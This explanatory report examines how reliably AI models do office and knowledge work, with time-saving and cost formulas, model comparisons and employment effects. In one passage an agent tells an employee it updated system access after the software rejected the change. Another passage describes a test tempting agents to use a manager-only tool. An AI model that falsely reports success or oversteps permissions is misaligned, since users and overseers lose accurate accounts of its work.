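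In a survey by Epoch AI, workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none (about 60% with minor edits and 6% unchanged). They revised another 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. These figures come from at most 469 of the 1,106 people surveyed, because only 469 had used AI for work in the previous week.

Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks when AI did part of the task, and on 53% when it did most or all of it. In both cases, about one in six tasks took longer than before. As Epoch AI points out, workers may hand over more of a task when AI is already good at it, so handing over more won't necessarily save more time.

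One in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis had moved to AI most often, for 7.1% of respondents, while 5.7% had handed over the reading of documents and 5.3% their record-keeping.

The savings seem modest for most people. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour that week, and 31% said one to two hours, which is at most 5% of a 40-hour week. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found an average saving of 1.9% across 156 work tasks. The largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer with AI, mainly ones involving physical coordination or customer complaints.

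### Why light editing doesn't prove the work was good

The size of an edit is a poor measure of how serious the mistake was or how long it took to find. Changing one digit in a budget is a minor edit, but the worker may have spent half an hour checking the accounts to find the error. This may be one reason Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved.

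Workers also can't correct errors they don't notice, such as a deadline missing from the summary of a contract they haven't read. Editing rates for summaries could be low because the summaries are good or because workers can't judge them.

The survey also covers only the tasks for which people use AI. A worker who tried it for monthly forecasts, got useless results and gave up no longer has any AI forecasts to report. Low editing rates therefore partly reflect workers choosing to use AI for tasks it does well.

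Some edits aren't corrections, so the 6% figure probably understates the output's quality. Raters in the MIT study thought 60% of answers were usable without edits. They were judging prepared examples, while a worker sending a real email might add a greeting or a joke about last week's meeting even if nothing was wrong with the draft.

### Success rates from real conversations

Companies that run AI services can study users' conversations directly. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the rest came from conversations in which the user had clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down.

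The researchers used language models to match each conversation to work activities in O*NET and to judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task. They also estimated how much of the activity Copilot could help with. Copilot did best at writing, communicating and explaining, and worst at analyzing data and creating images. Activities with high completion rates also tended to get more thumbs-up ratings, with a correlation above 0.75.

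That correlation is encouraging for comparisons between activities, but judging a single conversation is much harder. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a test in which people read ChatGPT conversations and judged whether the task was complete. Their agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was only 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people and the language model was similarly low, at 0.29 in one comparison and 0.12 in another.

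One likely reason is that a transcript stops when the user stops typing. A user who leaves after the first answer may have got what they needed or given up. Someone who thanks Copilot for a sales forecast may find an error in it the next day. The transcript also doesn't show how long the user spent checking the answer.

The weak results for data analysis are also old. Models have improved greatly since 2024, and many can now run code instead of doing arithmetic in text. By 2026, workers in Epoch's survey had moved data analysis from people to AI more often than any other task. *AI in the Enterprise*, Microsoft's newer study (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that almost a quarter of requests to the workplace version of Copilot were for edits to text. Edits may be easier to check than new text, because the user often knows what the draft was supposed to say.

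### Harder tasks and longer tasks

Anthropic's Economic Index measures how success varies with the difficulty of the task. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data come from November 2025. Claude read each record and judged that it had succeeded in 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records.

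On Claude.ai, success fell only slightly with the complexity of the task, which Anthropic measured by the years of schooling a person would need to understand the request. The success rate was 70% for tasks that required less than a high school education and 66% for college-level ones. Task length made more of a difference in the API data, where success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Success fell much more slowly with length on Claude.ai.

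Anthropic suggests that users of Claude.ai do better on long tasks because they can break the work into steps and correct mistakes along the way. If so, users have already done some of the correcting by the time Claude records a success. A report that took 13 rounds of complaints and revisions may count the same as one that was right the first time. The API figure may instead understate success, because each record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, and a useful intermediate step could look like a failure.

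Another weakness is that Claude rated its own work, and there is evidence that models often favour their own output. Anthropic compared the ratings with a researcher's on a small set of conversations, and describes its measures as directionally accurate, not exact. Users also choose which tasks to bring, so the 67% success rate applies to those tasks and not to everything in someone's job.

Experience with Claude seems to help a little. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about three points when comparing users doing the same kind of task. Practice may explain the gap, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude before reaching six months.

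The January edition also has Claude estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. The average was 3.1 hours without it and 15 minutes with it, which suggests that people work about 12 times faster. But suppose the 33% of tasks that failed all had to be done again by hand. The average time would then be

15 + 0.33 × 186 ≈ 76 minutes,

since 3.1 hours is 186 minutes. The work would be about 2.4 times as fast, even before any time spent checking. This is only a rough calculation, because a failed task may still leave something useful, and long tasks may fail more often than short ones.

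### Experiments with workers

Randomized experiments can isolate the effect of AI because chance decides who gets it. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes one with over 6,000 workers at 56 companies. Those who used Copilot spent about half an hour less per week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. These savings are close to what workers report in surveys and far smaller than Claude's estimates. However, the experiment used an early version of Copilot, and finishing documents faster does not necessarily make them better.

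People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The trial is still a good reason to distrust small time savings that workers estimate from memory. It also makes the survey in the June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) harder to interpret. In that survey, 86% of Claude users said AI made them faster and 69% said it improved the quality of their work.

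The effect of AI on the quality of work depends heavily on the task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced much better work. On another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may well solve that problem. But many of the consultants accepted a wrong answer even though they had the skills to do the analysis themselves.

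It isn't settled which workers benefit most from AI assistance. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites several experiments in which less experienced workers gained most and one in which more experienced workers did. Inexperienced workers have more to gain from a competent first draft, but they may also be worse at spotting its mistakes.

### When a model saves time

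Whether a model saves time on a task depends on four things: how long it takes to write the request, how long it takes to check the result, how often the result is unusable, and how long it then takes to repair. On average, the model saves time if

prompting + checking + (1 − success rate) × repair < doing the task oneself.

Suppose a report takes a person 60 minutes. Prompting takes 5 minutes, the model succeeds 60% of the time, and a failed report has to be redone from scratch, which takes another 60 minutes. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average total is

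5 + 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes,

a saving of 21 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, the total is

5 + 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 69 minutes,

and the worker would have been better off without the model. The break-even point is 31 minutes of checking.

The table gives the average total in minutes for other success rates.

| Success rate | 10 minutes of checking | 40 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 90 |
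| 60% | 39 | 69 |
| 75% | 30 | 60 |
| 95% | 18 | 48 |

A model that fails almost three times out of four can still save time if its output is quick to check, but if checking is slow, it has to succeed more than three times out of four. Raising the success rate from 60% to 95% saves 21 minutes per report, while cutting the check from 40 minutes to 10 saves 30. An office may therefore save more time by making the output easier to check, for instance by asking for a page reference next to every figure, than by switching to a better model.

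Repairing a failed output often takes less time than starting again. If a failed report needs only 15 minutes of work, the total time with quick checking falls from 39 minutes to 21. But repair can also take longer, as when Epoch's researcher gave a model two rounds of feedback on a newsletter article and still wanted to rewrite it.

The time needed also varies a lot around the average. In the first example, the worker finishes in 15 minutes six times out of ten and needs 75 minutes the other four. Someone with 20 reports to write this month can count on saving several hours, but a person with one report due in an hour may prefer to write it themselves.

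Checking becomes a larger problem as agents produce more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week just to read everything their Claude agents wrote. The staff are instead building tools to monitor the agents, which also takes time that a count of minutes saved per task would leave out.

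### The cost of errors that checking misses

The calculation so far assumes that checking catches every failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model without that assumption. In the model, a worker chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to check the output, and redoes the task if the check reveals an error. More checking catches more errors, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last, because the obvious ones turn up first.

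Applied to the report, let *q* be the share of failures that checking catches. The average cost of using the model is then

prompting + checking + (1 − success rate) × *q* × repair + (1 − success rate) × (1 − *q*) × cost of a missed error.

Suppose the 10-minute check catches three quarters of the failed reports. The worker now spends

5 + 10 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 60 = 33 minutes

on the average report, compared with 39 when the check caught everything. Missing errors makes the worker look faster, because nobody repairs a report they believe is fine. But one report in ten now goes out with a serious error. If each of these takes colleagues ten hours to sort out, that adds 60 minutes to the average report, for a total of 93. The company would have been better off if the worker had written the report without AI in 60 minutes.

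That comparison is slightly biased against the model because it ignores the worker's own mistakes. If the worker would make a mistake that also loses 600 minutes in one report out of 20, writing a report by hand takes an average of 60 + 0.05 × 600 = 90 minutes, including the time lost to mistakes. The average with the model rises to 102 minutes, since the worker would also make mistakes in some of the reports they redo. Using the model still takes longer, but by 12 minutes instead of 33.

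The worker and the company may also have different reasons to check. The check and the repairs it leads to take an average of 28 minutes, and they prevent a missed error in 30% of reports. For the worker, that is worthwhile only if a missed error costs them personally more than

28 / 0.3 ≈ 93 minutes.

If the finance team fixes the errors and the worker only has to write an apology, it is quicker for the worker not to check at all. Huang and colleagues show that even workers who correctly weigh the consequences for themselves can delegate too much from the employer's point of view, without being lazy or trusting AI too much. They also show that a small change in someone's ability to check can make them switch abruptly from one way of working to another.

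A better model can make the final work worse. Suppose a missed error later takes up two hours of the worker's time. With the original model, checking is worthwhile, and 10% of reports go out wrong. The company then buys a model that gets 85% of reports right. Checking and repairs now take an average of about 17 minutes per report but save the worker only 13.5 minutes of later work, because there are fewer errors to catch. The worker stops checking, and 15% of reports go out wrong.

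A program that could catch the same errors in two minutes would solve this. Checking and repairs would then take the worker less than nine minutes per report, so checking would again be worth the time, and fewer than 4% of reports would go out with an error.

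## Which model is good enough for which job?

A model is good enough for a job if a worker can usually use its output without major revision. The output has to be correct and complete, and its tone has to suit its readers. The worse the consequences of an error, the more often the output has to meet this standard. A model that gets one draft in twenty wrong is fine for lunch invitations, where a mistake means sending a second email. If the same model writes letters telling patients what dose to take, someone has to check every letter.

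A single ranking of models can't account for how serious a mistake would be in a particular job. In 2025, for example, Haase and colleagues sorted eleven models into three groups based on their average marks. It is better to choose a model by comparing what the job demands with what each model can do, or by trying the models on the job.

### Matching a model's abilities to the work

Prunty and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Cambridge, turned their list of 18 cognitive abilities into a method for matching AI systems to work. It has four steps:

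1. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much each of about 19,500 test questions demands of each ability, from 0 to 5. The two models hardly agreed about attention or about remembering to do what one had planned, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the other 16 abilities into eight, because questions that demand one ability often demand certain others too.
2. Six AI systems answered the questions. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistical model estimated each system's level on the eight abilities. (ADeLe, which inspired this step, estimates each ability separately.)
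3. In a survey, 410 employees in six fields each picked the five work activities that mattered most in their job from a list of 18. For each activity they chose five essential abilities and divided 100 points among them.
4. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability levels, weighted by the employees' points.

The six systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, all of which are now old. On average, they were strongest at remembering facts (5.59), understanding other people (4.08) and language (4.02). They were weakest at keeping track of things out of sight (0.29), working out which actions or objects will produce a result (1.22), and planning (1.99).

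The systems differed far more in planning than in language. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and GPT-4o mini scored 0.03, but their language scores were 5.03 and 4.93. An office might therefore gain a lot from using the stronger model for project plans but little from using it to improve the wording of emails.

The next table gives suitability scores for six of the 18 activities, averaged over the six systems. Higher is better, but no particular score counts as a pass.

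| Activity | Warehousing | Manufacturing and repair | Data and programming | Administration and planning | Customer service, marketing, HR | Hospitality and sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admin (keeping records) | 3.41 | 3.41 | 3.07 | 3.34 | 3.18 | 3.64 |
| Researching | 3.47 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| Communicating | 2.74 | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Analysing data | 3.72 | 2.73 | 3.05 | 3.13 | 2.94 | 3.15 |
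| Problem solving | 2.95 | 2.44 | 2.70 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.92 |
| Long-term planning | 2.80 | 2.39 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.86 | 2.62 |

Record-keeping and research score well in every field, and problem solving and long-term planning score lower. Differences between fields come only from the employees' points, since every column covers the same six systems. Many of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty of about ±0.2. The highest score, for analysing data in warehousing, comes from a field with only 37 respondents, few of whom probably chose that activity.

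The method is more useful for deciding where to try AI first than for choosing between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, because employees weighted similar abilities heavily for almost every kind of work. Researching, admin and analysing data ranked highest when the researchers combined suitability with how important employees considered each activity.

The main limitation is that the points show which abilities matter for an activity, not how much of each it needs. Suppose employees give organising a product launch 70 points for language and 30 for planning. The scores of two of the systems would be

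GPT-4o mini: 0.7 × 4.93 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 3.46

o4-mini: 0.7 × 2.90 + 0.3 × 1.63 = 2.52.

Abilities and demands share a scale, so each model can be compared directly with what the launch needs. If it needs language at level 2 and planning at level 1, o4-mini meets both requirements and GPT-4o mini falls short on planning. GPT-4o mini looks clearly better overall because its good prose offsets its weak planning, but its plan wouldn't work.

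Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot, not to predict success. They also tested models without a harness, using text questions that seldom reached level 4 and never reached level 5. Nobody has yet compared the suitability scores with how well the systems do the actual work.

### How much reasoning does routine work need?

Choosing a model often includes choosing its reasoning effort, the setting for how much text it writes while reasoning before it answers. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared the low and maximum settings on 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices, processing refunds and reviewing access rights. The 840 runs used two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol.

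In each task, the agent's goal was to complete every item in a short queue, but the written rules it had to follow made this impossible. In the invoice task, one of the five invoices had no contract, so the agent had to suspend it. The agent also had a tool that would have pushed the invoice through, but the rules reserved that tool for a manager. In some versions, the agent received a status message saying that using the tool would count towards its goal.

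| | Terra, low | Terra, maximum | Sol, low | Sol, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 252 | 252 | 168 | 168 |
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Output tokens (median) | 483 | 862 | 539 | 938 |
| Input tokens (median) | 22,591 | 26,140 | 23,111 | 28,078 |
| Time in seconds (median) | 37 | 47 | 53 | 66 |

Low effort used about 43% fewer output tokens and took 20% less time. The study doesn't give costs in dollars, but the bill would probably fall by less than 43%, because most of the tokens are input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token and repeated input isn't discounted, low effort would cut the bill by about a fifth.

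Perfect scores at both settings don't show how much harder a task could get before low effort started to fail, nor do they prove perfect reliability. 420 faultless runs at low effort are still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.7%, or seven invoices in every thousand. Those runs also repeated just 14 tasks, which is weaker evidence than trying 420 different ones.

Xu and Wu limit their conclusion to tasks whose rules appear in the prompt, and a coding experiment suggests why that matters. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied both reasoning effort and the way users described a task. On one of its five tasks, agents given the original, loosely written description succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With more structured descriptions, they succeeded 99.6% of the time. On the other four tasks, effort made much less difference. An office that wants to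 use a cheap setting should probably first write down the rules that experienced staff keep in their heads.

### Can a small or open-weight model do the work?

The best open-weight models now compete with proprietary ones on office files. *EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM 5.3, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 240 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, slides, or several of these at once. In the harness Claude Code, GLM 5.3 scored 42.3 out of 100 and Sonnet 5 scored 33.9. The ranking reversed in another harness, OpenCode, where GLM 5.3 scored 25.0 and Sonnet 5 scored 32.5, so an office choosing between the two models by score could reach a different answer depending on which harness it tried.

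GLM 5.3 and Sonnet 5 both scored about 84 on the easy tasks in Claude Code, so either might do for simple work. On tasks that required several files to be consistent, GLM 5.3 scored 31 and Sonnet 5 scored 23.

Average scores can hide a large difference in reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the company's records were correct afterward.

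| Model | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (open-weight) | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen 3.8 27B is a small model by current standards, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It was 15 points behind Opus 5 on average, but 37 points behind in the share of tasks completed on every attempt. An office could identify the tasks a model does consistently and hand those over, which would be half of its tasks with Opus 5 but only one in nine with Qwen. Qwen completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that it will complete the same task again.

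Some failures looked like successes. In one run, a newly promoted employee asked for more access to an internal system. The software rejected the change with an error message, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access.

Extra training can partly make up for a model's smaller size. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen 3.8 27B in their simulated workplace, its average score rose to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. Training the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B raised its score only from 5.7% to 13.3%.

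How small a model can be also depends on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 98.7% of attempts at preparing data, and a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 80.0% using about 6.5 gigabytes of memory. Operating a computer through its screen is much harder. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), Qwen 3.8 27B completed 32.1% of such tasks. The earlier Qwen 3.6 27B completed 10.2%, so a trial from earlier in the year may already be out of date.

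Small models can also perform much worse outside English. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested the linguistic knowledge needed to teach reading and found that Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.7% in English and 51.9% in Kiswahili.

### A different model for each step

An office can use different models for different steps of a job. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested this with an assistant that controls lights and appliances. The assistant works in five steps, including classifying the request, choosing the device and writing code for new automations. A 26-billion-parameter model running locally was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 5 on four of the five. On writing code, it scored 80%, compared with 100% for Sonnet 5.

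A person then judged 46 requests on a working installation. With Sonnet 5 doing every step, 40 succeeded at a cost of $2.47. With Sonnet 5 doing only the planning and coding, 39 succeeded for $0.70. With local models throughout, 36 succeeded with no charge per request. Choosing devices accounted for most of the $2.47 because the model had to read a list of everything in the building, but a local model could do that step nearly as well.

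Office work has similar steps. A small model might sort incoming complaints by department and leave the replies to a larger one. But in the home assistant, one small model switched something on in response to 87% of requests for devices the building didn't have, and another refused every request it got. A complaint that belongs to no department would therefore be a good test case for the small model.

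### What a finished task costs

The price per token doesn't reliably predict the cost of a task, because models use very different amounts of text. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites a finding that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in about a third of 336 comparisons. In Moon's own test with 30 competition maths problems, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, while Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents each.

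On long engineering projects, the differences run to hundreds of dollars. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gives these figures from November:

| Model | Cost per attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $234.63 | 44.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $52.12 | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $38.65 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | about $1.40 | 12.4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest and cost $105.08 per attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol outscored the cheap open-weight model for about the same money, reaching 14.7% when it stopped. *PLE* (2026) found a similar gap on hard physical engineering problems. The best open-weight models costing less than $0.20 a task scored below 7%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.6% at $17.18 a task.

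Cheap models look better on easier or more repetitive work. *Retrieve, Match, Escalate* (2026) describes a company that uses an open-weight Qwen 3.6 model, run on its own servers, to match product listings. This costs about a seventh as much as using GPT-5.4. Its matches are correct as often as GPT-5.4's, but it misses slightly more of the true matches.

A routine office task uses so little text that the model costs less than even one minute of a person's time checking the result. The runs in Xu and Wu's study used roughly 23,500 tokens at low effort. In *OWE-Bench*, Fable 5.2 averaged about 50 cents per million tokens and GPT-6 Astra about $2.64. At those prices, one such task would cost about one cent with Fable 5.2 and six cents with GPT-6 Astra, though these estimates are rough because both averages depend on discounts for repeated input. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating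 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks, which is probably true of work that uses a lot of text.

### Reasons to run a model locally

Saving money is seldom a good enough reason for a small office to run a model on its own machines. It is a better reason when there is a steady flow of work, such as a hundred thousand documents a month, because the machines cost about the same whether they are busy or idle.

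Small models also use less energy. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running them, cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters uses 10 to 30 times less energy, time and computing power than one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model loses part of that advantage if it fails and has to start again.

Confidentiality is often the strongest reason to run a model locally. A hospital or law firm may be unable to send its files to an outside company, so its only alternative to a local model is doing the work by hand. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a university that built an assistant for student questions on a model with just 3 billion parameters, partly for privacy. Its developers consider the largest open-weight models out of reach for most institutions. They also point out that a local model stays the same until its owner replaces it, while a provider can change or withdraw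 a hosted one.

Logs, poorly secured disks and software that reports back to its maker can expose data even when a model runs locally (*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, 2026). The licence also needs checking. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) gives an example of a freely downloadable model that companies may not use in commercial products.

### A choice with invented figures

Suppose a company has to choose between a small model that costs $0.01 per document and succeeds 90% of the time, and a large one that costs $0.50 and succeeds 96% of the time. Checking a document costs $5 with either model and catches every failure. The average cost follows from the same reasoning as the break-even condition for saving time:

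model + checking + (1 − success rate) × repair.

If repairing a failed document costs $40, the totals are

small: 0.01 + 5 + 0.10 × 40 = $9.01

large: 0.50 + 5 + 0.04 × 40 = $7.10.

The large model costs 50 times as much to run but saves the company $1.91 per document. If a repair costs only $2, the totals are

small: 0.01 + 5 + 0.10 × 2 = $5.21

large: 0.50 + 5 + 0.04 × 2 = $5.58,

and the small model is cheaper. The choice changes at a repair cost of about $8.17, which is the 49-cent price difference divided by the difference of six percentage points in failure rates.

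The company could also start with the small model and give the large one only the documents that fail. The result depends on whether the two models fail on the same documents. With $40 repairs, the worst case is that all of the large model's failures are among the small model's. Out of every 100 documents, the small model then fails on ten and the large one rescues six of those. The average cost is

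5.01 + 0.10 × (5.50 + 0.4 × 40) = $7.16,

almost the same as using the large model for everything. If the large model rescues all ten, the cost falls to $5.56. So trying the small model first could save a lot and would cost at most six cents more, although it also takes longer when a document fails.

When each repair costs $2, checking accounts for most of the total cost whichever model the company uses. For an internal newsletter, where a missed error does little harm, the company might do better to skip the check and fix mistakes when readers point them out.

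### How an organisation can choose

The success rates in that example are the hardest figures to get, and published benchmarks can't supply them for a particular office. An organisation can estimate them itself:

1. **Divide the job.** List the steps, what each one needs as input and what an error in it would cost. Answering a complaint might consist of finding the order, deciding on a refund and writing the reply. A wrong refund costs more than a clumsy sentence, so these steps may need different models.
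2. **Sample real cases.** Take past cases at random and add some rare, difficult ones, including a few where the right response is to refuse or to ask a question. Use the languages, files and harness that staff will use. Fifty successes out of 50 still leave room for a failure rate of nearly 6%, and it takes roughly 300 cases per model to tell a 90% success rate from a 96% one reliably.
3. **Repeat the runs.** Give each model every case at least five times, starting with the cheapest model and the lowest reasoning effort that seem plausible. If the same cases keep failing, staff can handle those themselves.
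4. **Set the standard.** Before anyone reads the outputs, write down which errors make one unusable and how many failures the office can accept. Then have people who do the job mark the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Put the success rates and the checking times into the cost formula.
5. **Pilot the cheapest option that passes.** Let a few people use it for several weeks while a second person rechecks a random sample of what they approve. Record the time spent on checking and repairs, and any errors that customers or colleagues find later. Keep the test cases, and run them again whenever the model, the harness or the instructions change.

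## What do the findings imply for the automation of knowledge work?

A company that has tested a model on its own work knows which tasks it can hand over, but not how many people it will need afterwards. A job consists of many tasks, and someone still has to do the ones the model can't. If the model saves time, the company also has to decide whether to employ fewer people, take on more work, or do the same work better.

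### The limit on output per worker

Suppose a policy analyst works 40 hours a week, and a model takes over tasks that used to fill 26 of those hours, or 65%. These tasks no longer need any human time, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. Output per worker can then rise by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − 0.65) = 1 / 0.35 ≈ 2.9.

A faster or cheaper model wouldn't raise each analyst's output beyond 2.9 times its previous level, because the analyst's own tasks now determine how long the work takes. An employer that wants no more analysis than before could have 35 analysts do the work of 100, but it would need all 100 if it wanted 2.9 times as much.

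The 65% in this calculation is a share of hours. In Epoch AI's October test, the best models met 65% of the rubric items, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. The share of hours that needed no person could therefore have been close to zero.

Checking the model's work also lowers the limit. If the analyst spends 5 hours a week checking what the model did in place of those 26 hours, what used to be a week's work takes 19 hours, and output rises by a factor of only 2.1. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this part of work to grow. He compares work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun, made of checking and supervision, gets bigger (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

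Some people who know an office well think it could already get near the limit. Jason Furman once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which has a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did. That would be 3.5 times the output per person, which requires models to take over at least 71% of the hours. The estimate is one person's judgment about reproducing past work. Furman treats what the council should do in future as a separate and more important question.

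### When the remaining tasks become the bottleneck

The calculation assumes that people do their remaining tasks as before. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume instead that people can use the time freed by automation to do those tasks better. They build on a model by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, production depends on several essential activities, and doing one of them badly reduces the value of the whole (EIG, *The Last Ten Per Cent*).

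Gans and Goldfarb assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them, and that a machine does any task it takes over at a given quality. An invented example shows what follows. Someone has six hours to prepare a tender, which takes research, pricing and writing, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. With two hours on each, the tender scores

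2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Now a model does the research at quality 1, half as well as the person did. The person has three hours for each of the other tasks, so the score is

1 × 3 × 3 = 9.

The tender is better even though the research is worse. If the model's research improves to quality 2, the score doubles to 18, and any improvement in the pricing or writing raises the score by twice as much. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when a machine takes over part of their job.

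The last remaining task is the hardest to hand over. If the model does both research and pricing at quality 2, the person can spend all six hours writing, and the score is 24. To match that score, the model would have to write at quality 6, three times the original standard.

Companies may also gain from automation only if they automate several tasks together. Suppose the model works at quality 3, each point of the score is worth £100, and using the model costs £2,000 per task. The tender is worth £800 without the model. Automating only the research yields £2,700, or £700 after costs, which is £100 less than without the model. Automating both research and pricing yields £5,400, or £1,400 after costs, but a company that tried one task at a time would give up after the first.

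These results depend on extra time improving the work. A sixth hour on a routine email adds almost nothing, so an employer may prefer to cut the hours. Multiplying also suits a tender better than a stack of separate invoices, where one bad invoice doesn't spoil the others. For work like the invoices, adding up the automated hours is about right. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that where tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks a model could do, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

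Pay also depends on which tasks remain. The EIG article describes work by Autor and Thompson on whether a job requires more or less expertise after automation. If the job requires less, more people can do it, so employment may rise while wages fall.

### Will the effects come suddenly or gradually?

A model whose work reaches 65% of the required quality doesn't replace 65% of a worker. If it finds one third or even two thirds of the obligations in a contract, a lawyer still has to read the whole contract. Once it finds practically all of them, the lawyer no longer has to. Steady improvement could therefore have little effect on employment for years and then a large effect in a short time.

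The limit on output per worker rises in a similar way.

| Share of hours that need no person | Maximum output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Automating the first half of a job doubles output at most, but so does going from 90% to 95%.

Recessions could make the change more sudden. Lichtenberg cites research by the investment bank Goldman Sachs showing that routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell as a share of US employment in each of four recessions between the early 1980s and 2020, and that their share never recovered. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to follow this pattern and eventually displace up to 9% of workers.

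The main argument for gradual change is that some tasks require a more reliable model than others. A company can hand an internal newsletter to a model years before it hands over letters about medication. For some tasks, getting a model to handle the last difficult cases may always cost more than paying a person to do them, so partial automation could be permanent.

Companies also adopt AI at different speeds and with different results. According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 25.0% of US business establishments now use AI, and another 28.2% expect to within six months. Use is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, while growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. In an interview reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Furman divides companies into three groups: most don't yet use AI on a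 large scale, some have become less productive because they employ people to work out how to use it, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot.

Both arguments can be right, because a single department could change within months even if the whole economy takes decades. Sudden change across the economy would require many tasks and companies to cross their thresholds at about the same time. A recession or an unusually large advance in models might cause this.

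### Who gains and who loses within a job

When a model takes over part of a job, people with the same job title can fare very differently. Suppose two clerks, Ana and Ben, each spend half their time on records and half with customers. Ana rates 9 out of 10 for records and 5 for customer work, and Ben the reverse, so both average 7. If a model takes over the records and both spend all day with customers, Ben's average rises to 9 and Ana's falls to 5.

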